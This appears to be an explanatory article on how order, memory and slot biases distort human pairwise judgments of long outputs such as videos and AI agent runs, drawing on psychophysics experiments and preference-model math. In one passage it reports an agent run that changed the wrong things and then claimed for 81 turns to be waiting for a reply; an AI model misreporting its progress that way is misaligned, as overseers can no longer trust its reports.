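# Order and memory biases when people compare long videos, transcripts and agent runs

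## What is being compared, and where can order and memory enter?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two things is better, with or without the option of a tie. Developers of AI systems collect many such judgments by showing a person two model outputs for the same request and asking which is better. If the outputs are short answers, the person can keep both in view and look back and forth. This doesn't work for fifteen-minute videos, very long transcripts or *agent runs*. An agent run, also called a trajectory, is the record of everything a model did and observed while operating a computer by itself, perhaps for an hour. A judge has to take in each of these *long sequential outputs* over time, and by the end of the second has to rely on memory of the first.

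When people rely on memory to compare outputs, their verdict can depend on which output came first, which moments came last and how long they waited before answering. Few experiments have tested this on outputs that run for many minutes. Most of the evidence comes from tones, short clips and other simple material, and it is unclear how well these findings apply to longer outputs.

### What the comparisons are for

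One use of comparisons is to train models. Most people find it hard to score an answer but much easier to say which of two they prefer. Developers use these preferences to fit a reward model, a program that gives any output a single score, then train the main model to produce outputs that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the popularity of pairwise labels to their simplicity and to how well they fit probabilistic models of choice. It also warns against treating them as ground truth, since labelers work under time pressure and may, for instance, prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful.

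Comparisons are also used to rank whole systems. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupation. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

People also compare agent runs directly. In *RideWay* (2026), annotators see two conversations in which an agent completed the same task, and they judge whether A or B was more efficient or the two tied. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds its pairs of runs mostly from AI models' scores, then has two people check a sample of pairs by picking the better run in each. This work is slow too. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts needed 68 minutes per case to compare plans and code for testing agents, with the agents' execution traces also available to read.

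### From verdicts to scores

Nearly everyone who turns such verdicts into scores uses some form of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $i$ equal the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give a probability of one half. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that only this difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

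For a worked case, take Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVideoBench*, who asked people to compare videos that nine AI agents had made by writing code. They fitted the model to the votes that named a winner and put the scores on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points conventionally means odds of ten to one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out at 1242 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1121. The gap of 121 points is 0.70 in the units of the formula, and $e^{0.70}$ is about 2. The model therefore predicts that people who pick a winner will pick Astra's video about twice as often as Sonnet's, or 67% of the time. (The scores have wide margins, 1134 to 1387 for Astra, so this is a best estimate and not much more.)

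The formula has no term for which video the judge saw first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind it, including that the score difference alone determines the probability and that the annotator has no separate effect. It notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. If judges favor whatever they saw last, the fitting procedure can account for that preference only by changing the scores.

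The version for agent runs also assumes that a reward in the first minute counts exactly as much as the same reward in the last, because it simply adds rewards up. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual recipe, which gives every step of a segment a reward, sums the rewards for each segment, and feeds the difference between the two sums into the same formula. Training then adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices probable. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With the 67% from above, the penalty is 0.40 for a vote for the favorite and 1.10 for a vote for the other side, so surprising votes affect the rewards more. Knox and colleagues think the recipe is flawed, for a reason unrelated to memory. The preferences they collected fitted better with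 a model in which people respond to how far each decision fell short of the best available one.

### Two forty-minute recordings

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim. It must read receipts, find the order in a mailbox, fill in an old web form, and respond to an email that arrives midway and changes the amount. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes a task much like this among its 108 computer workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so forty minutes is a reasonable length for such a task.

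Two agents attempt the task. In run X, the agent misses the email at minute 14, carries on smoothly and submits a neat claim for the wrong amount. In run Y, which is the better run, the agent fumbles with the form for ten minutes but catches the email and submits the right amount after an untidy finish. A judge watches X, then Y, and clicks "A" or "B" to say which agent did better.

While X plays, the judge has to notice what matters, which may be very little of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a 22-minute run in which the agent took 98 actions but changed only two things in the outside world, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, which would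 be around minute seven of a forty-minute recording. Later steps can hide such a fault. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, show a 115-step recording of a design task in which a pentagon takes the place of the required triangle. The recoloring and export then go exactly as requested, so the run looks like a success.

In *within-output weighting*, some moments of an output affect the judgment of the whole more than others, as when a judge lets the tidy last minutes of X outweigh the missed email. The best-known claim about this weighting, the peak-end rule, is that people judge a remembered episode largely by its most intense moment and its end.

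When X ends, the judge has only a compressed memory of it. Leroy and D'Argembeau (2025), in *The Role of Event Number and Duration in Time-Compressed Memory Replay*, showed 72 young adults clips of one to three everyday actions, each lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The participants then replayed each clip in their minds, pressing a key when the replay started and when it ended. Replaying a short action took about as long as the action itself. Replaying a longer one took less time than the action, and even less when the action was one of several. If memory already loses some of a 12-second action, it must lose a great deal of forty minutes, but we can't determine how much, or which parts, from clips this short.

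The impression may also contain a verdict. In *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, Hastie and Park (1986) distinguished on-line judgments, which people form as information arrives, from memory-based judgments, which they form later from what they can recall. A judge who decided "competent, but missed something" as X finished can still hold that view after forgetting every receipt, while one who starts thinking about quality only at minute 80 has to rely on what they still remember.

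Next, the judge has to remember X while viewing forty minutes of very similar screens. *Forgetting during a delay* enters here, and it continues if the judge answers later that day or the next day. In successive viewing, the first output is always the older memory, so delay and order are confounded. An experimenter can separate their effects by varying the wait while keeping the order fixed.

The judge then compares a fading impression of X with a fresh one of Y. An *order effect* is any change in the verdict caused by which of the two came first. In Hellström's sensation-weighting model, for example, order effects arise because judges blend each stimulus with an internal reference level and give the first and second stimuli different weights.

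An animal experiment gives some reason to treat these steps as separate. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, let two monkeys choose between juices offered either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose more erratically and favored the second offer. Recordings from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, linked the erratic choices to weaker value signals for the individual offers. The bias toward the second offer appeared only when the monkey compared the two. Another bias, toward the juice the monkey generally preferred, appeared later, shortly before it responded. Choosing between juices offered seconds apart is very different from office work, so the separation of stages is more useful here than the direction of the bias, which may not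 carry over.

The last step is the judge's click, where *slot bias* can enter. This is a tendency to choose a screen position or a label, such as left or "A", whatever it contains. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, 17 listeners had to pick one of three identical sounds played in succession. They chose the first 37.65% of the time and the last 28.60%. This could be a preference for the first button or an effect of hearing that sound first. The design cannot separate the two, because the first sound always went with the first response. The terminology doesn't clearly separate them either. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that what some researchers call position bias, others call interval bias.

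### Why the four need separate remedies

If most judges wrongly prefer X, the remedy depends on the cause. For an order effect, the researcher can show Y first to half of the judges, which is the simplest form of counterbalancing. This doesn't correct within-output weighting, because X ends neatly whether it plays first or second. Judges would need something that directs them to minute 14, such as a checklist or a separate rating for each part of the run. To limit forgetting, they can take notes and answer promptly. For slot bias, the researcher can shuffle the labels or the sides of the screen, as *LH-Bench* (2026) does when it randomizes left and right for every vote.

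A study that shuffles the labels "A" and "B" but always plays the older system's recording first controls for slot bias but not for the order effect. If the study instead swaps the playing order and always labels the first recording "A", it balances both biases, but researchers can't tell which one was present.

### Successive viewing, side-by-side viewing and free return

How much of this applies depends on how the outputs are displayed. The running example uses successive viewing, in which one output ends before the other begins. Comparison depends most on memory in this kind of display.

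Side-by-side viewing puts both outputs on the screen together. Diao's annotators used two synchronized players for videos with target lengths between 8 seconds and 15 minutes. *PAWS* (2026), a study of learning from preferences about robot movements, also placed two videos next to each other, but gave each its own play, pause and stop buttons. A labeler with that layout can play the left clip to the end and then the right one, which amounts to successive viewing. Synchronized players prevent this, but the viewer still looks mostly at one picture at a time and picks one soundtrack to hear. In office recordings, the two agents also soon reach different stages of the task, so minute 20 of X no longer matches minute 20 of Y.

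When judges can return freely to any part of a run, they rely less on memory for the facts. A judge who doubts whether the agent in X ever opened the email can go back and check. Memory still affects which doubts occur to the judge, and the reading takes time. The annotators in *OSReward* (2026) worked this way, although they judged single runs rather than pairs. They used a website where they read every screenshot, thought and action before deciding, and annotation and rechecking took roughly 800 hours.

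### Bias and noise

A bias here is a change in the verdict that no difference in quality explains. Order bias can be tested directly by swapping which recording plays first, leaving both unchanged, and checking whether the share of judges who prefer X changes. Bias in how judges weight moments within one output is harder to identify, because the end of a run, when the agent submits the claim, may deserve extra weight. The weighting is a bias only when a moment affects the verdict by more than it contributes to the quality of the work.

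Noise is variation with no consistent direction. The same judge might answer differently on another day. In the monkey experiment, Shi and colleagues plotted how often an animal chose one juice against the ratio of the amounts offered, which gives an S-shaped curve. Noise flattens this curve, and bias shifts it sideways. When the offers were shown in sequence, the curve was both flatter and shifted.

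More data reduce noise but not bias. Diao and colleagues also used AI models as judges to score the videos. The averaged scores agreed with human preferences on only 73% of individual pairs, yet they ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Scattered errors had largely canceled out over the 239 tasks. If every judge had favored the video that played last, and one system's videos had always played last, adding more tasks would not have removed the bias.

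Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, encountered this problem in a much simpler form. In one of their standard methods, people compare two successive tones, lights or durations. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* explains that this method measures the limits of the senses properly only if people do not favor one interval over the other, but that a series of studies found several kinds of bias.

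## Why does the order of two things change which one seems greater?

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, compared weights by lifting one and then the other. In *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) he reported that his judgments depended partly on which weight he lifted first. Psychologists now call this the *time-order error*. It is positive when people overestimate the first of two successive stimuli relative to the second, and negative when they underestimate it. With a negative error, the second of two equal weights feels heavier.

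A simple way to measure the error is to present the same stimulus twice and ask people which was greater. If 40% answer "first" and 60% answer "second", the error is −20 percentage points. Researchers can also strengthen the first stimulus until people choose it half the time, then report the size of the increase.

Hellström (1978), in *Factors producing and factors not producing time errors*, noted that most experiments had found negative errors for strong stimuli and positive, or less negative, errors for weak ones. With two loud tones, for example, the second tends to seem louder, while with two soft tones the first does. A habit of answering "second" might explain an error that always had the same sign, but any explanation of this pattern has to account for why the strength of the stimuli matters.

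The tones, weights, bars and vibrations behind these explanations last a few seconds at most.

### Comparing two blends

According to the difference model in psychophysics, which fits common sense, people compare two tones by subtracting how loud the second felt from how loud the first felt. Order has no effect in this model, except perhaps through a fixed preference for one answer.

In the sensation-weighting model, people instead subtract two blends of sensation and *reference level*, the judge's internal standard for typical magnitude. Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, writes the felt difference $d$ as

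$$d = k\{[s_1\psi_1 + (1-s_1)\psi_{r1}] - [s_2\psi_2 + (1-s_2)\psi_{r2}]\}.$$

Here $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the sensations that the two stimuli produce, such as how loud each tone feels. The weights $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how much of each blend comes from the stimulus. The remainder, $1-s_1$ or $1-s_2$, comes from the reference levels $\psi_{r1}$ and $\psi_{r2}$, which can differ slightly between the first and second stimulus. The constant $k$ only sets the units. The first stimulus seems greater when $d$ is positive, and the second seems greater when $d$ is negative.

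Hellström and Rammsayer (2015), in *Time-order errors and standard-position effects in duration discrimination*, describe the reference level as pooled information from many stimuli. It is normally near the middle of the range the judge has encountered, though stimulation from outside the experiment can shift it. Weights are usually between 0 and 1, but the model also allows a weight above 1, which moves a stimulus away from the reference level.

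To find the time-order error, suppose that the two stimuli are equal, so $\psi_1 = \psi_2 = \psi$, and that they share one reference level $\psi_r$. Then

$$d = k\{s_1\psi - s_2\psi + (1-s_1)\psi_r - (1-s_2)\psi_r\} = k(s_1 - s_2)(\psi - \psi_r).$$

The error disappears if the two weights are equal or the stimuli are exactly at the reference level. Otherwise, its sign depends on which stimulus has more weight and on whether the pair is above or below the reference level.

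In this example, $k=1$, the first stimulus has a weight of 0.6, the second has a weight of 0.8, and the reference level is 50. If both stimuli are 80, the first blend is $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 50 = 68$ and the second is $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 50 = 74$. The table shows three more pairs.

| First, then second | First blend | Second blend | $d$ | Which seems greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
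| 80, then 80 | 68 | 74 | −6 | the second |
| 20, then 20 | 32 | 26 | +6 | the first |
| 82, then 80 | 69.2 | 74 | −4.8 | the second |
| 80, then 82 | 68 | 75.6 | −7.6 | the second |

Both stimuli of 80 move toward 50, but the first moves further, so it ends up lower. Both stimuli of 20 also move toward 50, and again the first moves further, so it ends up higher. In the last two rows one stimulus really is stronger, yet the second one wins in either order. To tie with a second stimulus of 80, the first would have to reach 90. (The margins still contain some information. The stimulus of 82 wins by 7.6 in one order and loses by only 4.8 in the other, so averaging over both orders would favor it.)

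If the reference level comes from the surrounding stimuli, the same pair should produce opposite errors when it is surrounded by louder stimuli and by quieter ones. Hellström's 1978 experiment tested this with pairs of one-second tones, 1.5 seconds apart. Each pair contained a standard tone and another that was equal to it or differed by 2 or 4 decibels. The standard alternated between 50 and 70 decibels for 20 students and between 30 and 50 for another 20, so both groups judged pairs around 50 decibels. For those pairs, students who also heard the 70-decibel tones answered "first louder" 46% of the time and "second louder" 14% of the time. Students who also heard the 30-decibel tones answered "first louder" 26% of the time and "second louder" 51% of the time. The error thus depends on how loud a pair is relative to the rest of its series.

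### Why blending can help

Blending makes sense when a judge's impression of a stimulus is unreliable. Suppose most tones in a series are around 50 and the judge remembers the last one as 90. Tones of 80 are more common than tones of 100, so if the memory is wrong, it is more likely to be too high than too low. The best guess is therefore somewhat below 90.

In the simplest version, the tones and the errors of memory both follow bell curves. If the tones have variance $\tau^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the guess with the smallest average squared error gives the remembered value a weight of

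$$s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

and the average of the series the rest. Let the tones have a standard deviation of 20. An impression with a typical error of 10 then deserves a weight of $400/500 = 0.8$, while one with a typical error of 16 deserves $400/656$, or about 0.6. These are the weights from the table. They suit a judge whose impression of the first stimulus has become noisier than the impression of the second, and blending reduces the typical error for the first stimulus from 16 to about 12.5.

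Hellström gives the same reason for the model without this formula. The reference level substitutes for magnitudes that memory has lost or blurred, which helps people tell stimuli apart. The judge answers correctly more often over the whole series, but has a predictable bias toward picking the second of two strong stimuli. The reference level also helps only if it suits the series. If a judge brings a standard from another series, blending pulls the first impression toward the wrong value.

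### Contraction toward past stimuli

*Contraction bias* is the tendency to overestimate a remembered stimulus that is small compared with the rest of its series and to underestimate one that is comparatively large. Harry Hollingworth described it about a century ago, after asking people to remember the size of a square card and then pick its match from a set. They picked cards that were too large for the small squares and too small for the large ones.

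Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011), in *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, derived this bias from Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with prior knowledge of which magnitudes are common. They first consider two extreme cases. In one, a judge has completely forgotten the first of two bars but sees the second clearly. This judge should call the first bar longer if the second is shorter than the median bar, and shorter if the second is longer than the median. In the other, the judge is equally unsure about both bars, so the prior affects them equally and the bias disappears. Most people should fall between these extremes, with a noisier impression of the bar they have to remember.

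Ashourian and Loewenstein then showed students a horizontal bar for one second, a blank screen for another second, and a second bar that stayed until they said which was longer. The two bars were equal on about half of the trials, though nobody told the students this. The students called the first bar longer about 60% of the time when the bars were the shortest in the series, and 28% of the time when the bars were the longest.

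A different group saw bars of 50 to 200 pixels instead of 150 to 600, and the pattern moved with the range. The same bar could therefore count as long in one group and short in the other, much like Hellström's 50-decibel tones. The bias also appeared quickly, and was about as strong in the first 20 trials with equal bars as in the last 20, although so few trials give only a rough estimate of the difference.

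In the most informative experiment, four colors flashed on the screen between the bars on half of the trials, and the student had to recall one of them by its place in the sequence. This distraction made the students less accurate at comparing unequal bars, as one would expect if it disturbed their memory of the first bar. It also increased the contraction bias. From the shortest equal bars to the longest, the fitted share of "first longer" answers fell by 63 percentage points with the colors, compared with 19 points without them.

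The effect of the distraction also shows when the blending happens. While the students were looking at the first bar, they could not know whether colors would follow, so they had no reason to adjust their impression of it more on the trials with colors. Ashourian and Loewenstein conclude that prior knowledge affects the judgment later, when people recall the first bar or compare it with the second. If the same holds for recordings, watching the second recording would itself be the distraction.

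Ashourian and Loewenstein's model does not explain the students' general preference for the second bar. Across all the equal pairs, one group called the first bar longer 46% of the time and the other group 41%, when an unbiased judge would average 50%. Ashourian and Loewenstein subtracted this preference before fitting the model. They could have explained it by assuming that people expect short bars, but they point out that the opposite assumption would have explained the opposite preference just as well.

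In *Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network*, Schönsberg, Giana and colleagues (2025) report the same bias in touch. Sixteen people each compared about 1,000 pairs of vibrations and judged which of the two was stronger. They were right 90% of the time when a vibration of 80 millimeters per second came before one of 105, but only 69% of the time when the same two vibrations came in the opposite order.

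The average vibration in the series was close to 80, so a remembered 80 had little distance to move. A remembered 105 moved toward the 80 that came next, which made the two harder to distinguish. With the weights from the table and a reference level of 80, the calculated felt difference is 20 when the weaker vibration comes first and 15 when the stronger one does.

The average that memory drifted toward depended most on recent stimuli. The weaker the last vibration of the previous trial, the more often people correctly called the second vibration of the current pair stronger. Schönsberg and colleagues also reproduced the bias in a simulated network of neurons whose connections kept changing with their activity, although nobody had programmed the network to calculate probabilities. People can thus behave roughly as Bayes' rule recommends without doing anything like the calculation.

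### Order also affects sensitivity

Order also changes how small a difference people can detect. In a typical experiment, one stimulus, the *standard*, stays the same from trial to trial, while the other, the *comparison*, varies around it. Researchers measure the *threshold*, which is the difference people need to be right 75% of the time, so a lower threshold means people can detect smaller differences. The *Type B effect* is the threshold when the standard comes first minus the threshold when the comparison comes first.

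This effect is usually negative, meaning people notice a change more easily in the second stimulus than in the first. Lillie Martin and Georg Müller described it for lifted weights in the 1890s, but it received little attention for about a hundred years afterward. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) combined the experiments that reported separate thresholds for the two orders. The effect averaged −0.61 standard deviations for durations and −0.86 for other properties, such as brightness and line length. Ellinghaus and colleagues suspect that many researchers missed the effect because they averaged over the two orders before looking for it.

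The difference model doesn't easily explain this result. If people subtract one sensation from the other, a given change should be equally noticeable in either position. Adding a fixed preference for one answer doesn't help, because it shifts the point at which two stimuli seem equal without changing the threshold. Unequal weights do explain the result. If the weights are 0.6 for the first stimulus and 0.8 for the second, raising the first by 10 changes $d$ by 6, while raising the second by 10 changes it by 8. The threshold is then a third higher for changes in the first stimulus than in the second. On this account, unequal weights cause both the time-order error and the Type B effect.

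The order in which people judge more accurately can also depend on which stimuli the experimenter includes. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* reports two experiments in which people compared the pitch of a 1,000-hertz standard with that of a comparison tone. In one, with 152 people, the comparison tone could be higher or lower, and people were right 84% of the time when the standard came first and 76% when it came second. In the other, with 49 people, the comparison tone was always higher, and people were right 76% of the time when the standard came first and 84% when it came second.

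Contraction explains both results. When the other tones lie on both sides of the standard, past tones average near 1,000 hertz, so the memory of a standard that came first stays roughly accurate. When the other tones are all higher, the average is higher too, so the memory of the standard rises toward the tone that follows and the difference seems to shrink. This reversal depends only on the set of tones, so it doesn't require people to have become better at hearing either the first or the second tone.

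### Can the first stimulus have more weight?

The second stimulus had more weight in all the worked examples so far, but the model doesn't require this. If the weights in the table were swapped, two stimuli of 80 would give +6 instead of −6, and the first would seem greater.

When people compare the loudness of two tones, very short intervals seem to give the first tone more influence on the answer. Hellström and Rammsayer summarize an experiment that Hellström published in 1979. When the tones and the gap between them each lasted at least a second, the second tone had more influence. When the tones lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds and the gaps 100 to 700 milliseconds, the first tone had much more. Hellström proposes that in a rapid sequence the first tone interferes with the perception of the second, whereas over longer intervals people lose information about the first.

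The evidence on durations is more disputed. Hellström and Rammsayer asked people to compare time intervals that began and ended with a flash of light. With a one-second standard, the threshold was 24% lower when the standard came first, which is the usual negative Type B effect. With a standard of a tenth of a second, it was 70% higher when the standard came first, a large positive effect. Their second experiment, which used bursts of noise, gave less consistent results. The effect was positive for standards of 215 and 464 milliseconds but seemed to turn negative again at 100 milliseconds, although the first experiment had found a positive effect for similar sounds at that duration. They could not explain the discrepancy.

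Such reversals matter because a simpler theory rules them out. In the *internal reference model*, people blend only the first stimulus with the past and compare the result directly with the second. On trial $n$, the internal reference is

$$I_n = g\,I_{n-1} + (1-g)X_{1,n},$$

where $X_{1,n}$ is the perceived magnitude of the first stimulus and $g$ is the share that comes from earlier trials. The second stimulus always has its full weight, so the Type B effect can be negative or zero but never positive.

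In *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) looked for a positive Type B effect in conditions where it seemed most likely. They tested 160 people in four experiments, with standards of 80 or 500 milliseconds, gaps of 200 or 900 milliseconds, and intervals that a light either filled or only marked out. The Type B effect was negative in every condition.

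They also listed the earlier duration experiments that had found positive effects, the most striking of which came from Hellström and his coauthors. All of these experiments had used staircase procedures, in which the comparison changes after each answer and researchers calculate a threshold from the values it takes. If the standard lasts only 50 milliseconds, the comparison can approach zero before it is short enough for people to judge reliably. A general bias toward one answer can then look like a difference in sensitivity. Kelber and colleagues instead fixed the set of comparison durations in advance. *The Positive Type B Effect as a Procedural Artefact from Biased Staircases*, by Ellinghaus, Kelber and colleagues, reports that simulated staircases with very short standards also produced positive effects that did not reflect real sensitivity.

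This makes the reversal for durations doubtful, though it doesn't settle every case. For example, running out of room near zero is a less obvious problem for a standard of 464 milliseconds. The dispute also doesn't affect Hellström's result for loudness, because he estimated the weights from people's answers about which tone was louder, without a staircase. And the internal reference model cannot produce Fechner's time-order error unless one adds a response bias.

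The dispute matters less for two forty-minute recordings. All the reported reversals involve stimuli shorter than half a second, whereas the recordings start forty minutes apart. If the model applies to recordings at all, memory loss seems far more likely than interference between rapid stimuli, so the first recording should have less weight. People would then favor the second of two good runs but the first of two bad ones. This prediction assumes that people blend impressions of quality the way they blend loudness, which experiments on tones cannot establish.

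### Response bias and desensitization

Some researchers think they can explain the time-order error without blending. In *A model for the time-order error in contrast discrimination*, Alcalá-Quintana and García-Pérez (2011) modeled it as a single comparison process affected by sources of contamination. One source is temporary desensitization, in which a strong visual pattern can briefly leave the eye less responsive, so the next pattern looks fainter. Short gaps between stimuli or trials leave less time to recover. Another source is response bias, as when people who can't tell the patterns apart habitually press the same button. Their experiments on visual contrast tested whether these factors account for the error.

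The difference model can include response bias as a criterion, $\gamma$. A judge answers "first" when $X_1 - X_2$ exceeds $\gamma$. An unbiased judge has a criterion of zero, and a judge with a negative criterion answers "first" too often. A constant criterion favors the same position whether the tones are loud or soft.

Hellström's 1978 experiment could test a different version, in which people like to say "louder". He asked half of the students whether the first tone was louder or softer than the second, and the other half whether the second was louder or softer than the first. A preference for the word "louder" would favor the first tone in one half and the second tone in the other, but this did not happen. For the 50-decibel pairs that students heard alongside 70-decibel ones, with the standard first, both groups usually found the first tone louder. Students asked about the first tone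 called it louder 255 times and softer 68 times, while those asked about the second tone called it softer 294 times and louder 96 times.

A constant preference for one position also cannot explain these results, because the error changed sign between the loud and soft tones within each group. Hellström conceded that complicated enough decision rules could always reproduce such data. But the rules would have to change with both the loudness of the pair and the question, which makes them much less plausible than a change in what people perceive or remember.

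The pitch experiments give another reason to doubt response bias. When the other tone could be higher or lower than the standard, people said the first tone was higher on 49.2% of trials, which is almost no overall preference, yet they still did much better when the standard came first. Response bias is also a poor explanation for the effect of the distracting colors in Ashourian and Loewenstein's experiment. The colors made students' answers for short and long bars diverge. Students who remembered the first bar less well might have guessed more often, but a habit of guessing "second" would have affected short and long bars alike.

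Desensitization doesn't explain Hellström's results with tones any better. In the group that heard 50 and 70 decibels, each 50-decibel pair followed a pair around 70. If the louder tones had left the ear less responsive, the effect should have been stronger on the first 50-decibel tone than on the second, making the first seem softer, but people tended to find it louder. It is also unclear how desensitization could make a bar look shorter or longer when it appeared at a random place on the screen, a second after the previous one. Desensitization remains a reasonable candidate explanation for flashes and contrast patterns, especially when they come in quick succession.

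García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also argue that the Type B effect comes from fitting the wrong curve to the data. Ellinghaus and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect appears in decades of experiments that estimated thresholds in different ways.

Response bias probably still contributes. It could explain why Ashourian and Loewenstein's students chose the second bar slightly too often overall, and Schumacher and Voss (2023) note in *Duration discrimination* that research has not entirely ruled out biases in the decision itself. Hellström and Rammsayer allow for such biases by adding a constant $b$ to the sensation-weighting equation. Two equal stimuli at the reference level then give $d = b$, because the weighting produces no error there. An experimenter could distinguish response bias from unequal weights by pairing equally good recorded runs at several levels of quality.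 Response bias would favor the same position at every level, whereas unequal weights would favor one position for the best runs and the other for the worst.

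## How large is the order effect in people's preferences, including preferences between model outputs?

In 1967, the psychologist S. D. Koh published a similar experiment with music instead of recorded runs. One group rated musical excerpts for pleasantness. Koh then played a second group pairs of excerpts with equal average ratings, leaving six seconds between the two, and asked which was more pleasant. According to Hellström, these listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. Across all pairs, the second excerpt had only a slight advantage.

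Unequal weights can explain this reversal, as they did for loud and soft tones. The reversal also means that the order effect has no single size, since large effects in opposite directions can average out to almost nothing. Koh's vocal excerpts lasted a minute each, which is unusually long for this kind of experiment but much shorter than most agent runs.

### Color patterns and jingles

Two excerpts with the same average rating may still differ a lot for a particular listener. Hellström therefore measured each person's taste separately. In one experiment, 32 students compared two-color patterns shown for a tenth of a second each. In the other, 30 people compared seven-note jingles lasting 1.4 seconds. Each experiment had five items, and everyone judged every pair in both orders and with four different gaps, none longer than four seconds. They pressed "1" if they preferred the first item,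 "2" for the second, and "0" if they couldn't decide.

Each person's score for an item depended on how often they chose it. Every item came first as often as it came second, so a general preference for one position canceled out of the scores. Hellström then estimated each person's weights from the equation

$$d = B_1\psi_1 - B_2\psi_2 + A.$$

Here $d$ is 100 when the person chooses the first item, −100 when they choose the second, and 0 when they can't decide. The scores $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ average zero, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the weights from the sensation-weighting model multiplied by its constant $k$. If both items are average, $d = A$, so $A$ is the overall advantage of coming first, in percentage points.

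The second item had significantly more weight than the first in both experiments. It also had an overall advantage in both, but this was not significant (p = 0.085 for the patterns and 0.35 for the jingles). Hellström nevertheless treats the advantage as real and suggests that people's reference level may have included the gray screen and the rumble of the computer's fan, which were less attractive than the average pattern or jingle. Most items would then have been above the reference level, where the second item's greater weight favors it.

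He and a colleague later ran larger versions of both experiments, with about 80 people in each. The overall advantage was about one percentage point for the jingles and less than half a point for the patterns, and neither differed significantly from zero. The weights still differed clearly, with the second jingle having 38% more weight than the first and the second pattern 14% more.

For example, suppose a listener would choose each of two jingles over the others three times out of four. Both jingles then have a score of 8 on the scale of these experiments. The average weights were 4.2 for the first jingle and 5.8 for the second, so with a reference level of zero the predicted difference is $(4.2 - 5.8) \times 8$, or about −13 points. The listener would choose the second jingle about 56% of the time. If they usually chose the others over both jingles, the first would win by the same margin.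 For two equally well-liked patterns, the second would win about 53% of the time.

The larger study also helps separate order from slot bias. In the successive experiments, the "1" key always stood for the first item, but a habit of pressing one key would have changed only the overall advantage, not the weights. The researchers also showed the patterns side by side to 82 people, at least 46 of whom also judged patterns shown one after the other. When the patterns were side by side, the left and right ones had nearly equal weights, and neither side had a reliable advantage. The unequal weights therefore seem to depend on seeing one pattern after the other.

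Neither set of experiments can show how the effect would grow over forty minutes. Lengthening the gap from a tenth of a second to 2.7 seconds made no significant difference for the patterns. The difference between the weights for the jingles grew with the gap in the smaller experiment, but not significantly in the larger one.

### How the question can change the effect

Order has a much larger effect when it is part of the question's wording. Hellström describes a 1995 study in which Michaela Wänke and colleagues asked students to compare tennis and soccer. When the question named tennis first, 35% found tennis more exciting, compared with 77% when it named soccer first. The students also compared their male and female high-school teachers. When the question named the female teachers first, 12% found the male teachers more empathic, compared with 55% when it named the male teachers first.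 The order effect thus favored the sport named second but the teachers named first.

Hellström's explanation is that the second item again had more weight. This would explain the result if students thought sports were better than average and teachers worse, which he assumed but did not measure. Wänke suggested instead that the question sets a *direction of comparison*. When people compare X to Y, they start with the features of X and check whether Y has them too, so they may overlook features that only Y has.

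Later experiments with printed words support the idea that direction matters. Hellström and his colleague asked students to complete sentences such as "apple I like more than pear" by choosing from options between "much more" and "much less". The students tended to prefer the first of two attractive things, such as an apple and a pear, but the second of two unattractive ones, such as a headache and a stomachache. The first item must therefore have had more weight, the reverse of Koh's pattern.

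In a follow-up, the position of the words on the page had little effect by itself. 168 students chose between arrows pointing at one word or the other, which removed the direction from the sentence. The left and right words then had the same weight, and the pattern disappeared. It returned when another 174 students saw the original sentence with one word above the other. The upper word, which was the subject of the sentence, had about 10% more weight than the lower one.

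This still doesn't explain the tennis result. If the subject of a comparison has more weight and students like both sports, the sport named first should do better, but it did worse. In practice, asking "Is B better than A?" may produce a different order effect from asking "Which is better?", even when judges watch the same recordings in the same order.

### Experiments in which the first option gains

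Other researchers have found that attractive options have an advantage when they come first. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) offered 207 adults at a Boston train station a choice between two similar pieces of bubble gum. An experimenter placed the pieces on a clipboard one after the other, varying which brand came first and on which side. Of the 113 people who had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those who had time to think. The first piece was on each side equally often, so a preference for the left or right can't explain the 62%.

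Carney and Banaji conclude that people favor the first option when they choose automatically but not when they deliberate. However, the percentages for the two conditions differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the difference could be due to chance.

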